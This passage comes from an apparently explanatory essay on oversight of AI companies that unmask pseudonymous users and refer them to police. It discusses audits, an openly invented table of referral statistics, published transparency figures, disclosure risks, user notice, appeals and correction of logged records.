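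New state laws on AI seem unlikely to provide such an inspector. From 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, under a law similar to California's SB 53. The California law concerns catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. If auditors in Illinois focus on similar risks, they could examine how well a company detects work on biological weapons, but would have little reason to check whether it gave the police the right name.

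An inspector's findings should also lead to consequences. Frankle and colleagues leave punishment to the legal system. Replacing a misused key, as Green and colleagues suggest, limits further damage but doesn't help people whose names have already been revealed. Dismissing the trustee or prosecuting the employee would do more to deter others from misusing the power.

### The figures outsiders would need

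A total number of referrals says little without the steps that led to it. These invented figures describe two companies over six months.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts flagged | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Accounts reviewed by staff | 50,000 | 2,000 |
| Requests to unmask | 1,000 | 205 |
| Refusals | 795 | 0 |
| Openings | 205 | 205 |
| Police referrals | 200 | 200 |
| Errors: wrong person named | 4 | Not counted |
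| Errors: right person, no danger found | 90 | Not counted |
| Decisions reversed on appeal | 6 | 0 |

Both companies would announce 200 referrals. Company B never refused a request, perhaps because its staff ask only in clear cases or because the approver agrees to everything. Its staff also reviewed so few flagged accounts that they may have missed many dangerous users. Company A looks worse on errors only because it counts them, and it can count them only if the police report back. Requiring every company to count errors the same way would remove that disadvantage.

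Anthropic publishes some figures of this kind for bans. In the second half of 2025, it banned 1.45 million accounts, about twice as many as in the previous six months. About 52,000 users appealed and 1,700 won. If the same proportion of all the bans were wrong, there would have been about 47,000 mistakes. The real number could be much lower, because people who were wrongly banned have more reason to appeal.

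Anthropic's report on government requests also gives the number of accounts involved, which is useful because one request can cover many people. The 20 requests for non-content data in that period involved 55 accounts. The report does not count cases in which Anthropic contacts the police on its own initiative. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government requests and child safety reports, but not for voluntary police referrals, errors or reversals.

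OpenAI's Community Safety Report may fill some of these gaps. The company plans to publish one every six months, with anonymised examples and "relevant data". But as Rijo notes, OpenAI has not listed the measures it will include and can decide which findings are meaningful. It will also need to handle the examples carefully, since distinctive details can identify someone even when the name is removed.

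Even a complete count of referrals would leave out a case like Tumbler Ridge. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders rejected several reviewers' advice to alert the police in that case. To spot a pattern of such decisions, outsiders would need to know how often managers reject reviewers' recommendations.

### Disclosure that helps offenders

The main objection to publishing any of this is that offenders will read it. Frankle and colleagues warn that a gang in a quiet district might change its behaviour on learning that the local judge had approved any surveillance at all. They suggest that judges could sign ledger entries with group signatures, so that the public would know only that some federal judge had approved an order.

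An AI company could make the same mistake with statistics. If it published a daily count of openings related to biological weapons, and the count rose from zero to one the day after a man asked about anthrax, he might guess that investigators had his name. He would learn almost nothing from a six-monthly total for all kinds of misuse, and most urgent investigations would have progressed by the time the company published it.

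Delay and vagueness also make published figures less useful. Anthropic, like OpenAI, gives only a broad range for national security demands, and its figures come out a year late. The objection is strongest against publishing detection rules or individual cases while an investigation is under way. It is much weaker against publishing error counts, because an attacker learns little about avoiding detection from the number of innocent people a company has unmasked.

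### Notice, appeal and correction

Anthropic says it notifies users when a government requests their data, unless it believes the law forbids this or there is an emergency. That policy does not mention Anthropic's voluntary referrals.

Telling a suspect immediately could ruin an investigation, so notice may have to wait. American wiretap law generally requires courts to notify the people named in an order within 90 days of the wiretap ending, although a judge can postpone this. A postponed notice may never arrive, as with forgotten seals. AUDIT reduces this risk by publishing each seal's expiry date, so anyone can see when a court has missed it. Notice matters most to people the police clear, because those who go on trial will probably learn what happened anyway.

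A provider can leave a message in a pseudonymous account without knowing who holds the account. But if someone has stolen the credential, the thief may read the message instead of the holder. After an opening, the opener knows who the registered holder is and can contact her directly. Marta, the vet, could learn this way that a thief had used her key to ask about nerve agents.

To contest a decision to unmask her, a user would need to know which prompt led to it, which trigger the prompt met, who approved the unmasking and who received her name. An advocate could argue her side before the unmasking without knowing who she was. An appeal afterwards cannot undo the disclosure, but it can lift a ban, stop further use of the information and correct the record.

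The correction has to reach everyone who received the incorrect information. In the Brazilian case, that would have included the FBI and Brazil's justice ministry. The GDPR generally requires an organisation that corrects personal data to tell everyone it gave the data to, though separate rules cover police files.

If a log that nobody can edit contained names, it would preserve a false accusation permanently. If it contains commitments instead, the opener can add a correction and then destroy the false entry's text and its random number. The entry would remain in the log as a string of characters that nobody could, in practice, connect to Marta.

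Opening a pseudonym exposes more the longer it has been used. If Marta had one permanent label, whoever opened it could link her name to every conversation still stored under it. Opening a daily label would expose one day's conversations, and opening a plain group signature would expose only one prompt. If she is cleared, the provider can give her a new pseudonym and delete its record linking her name to the old one. Anyone who already has her name and her old conversations might still recognise her from what she writes next.
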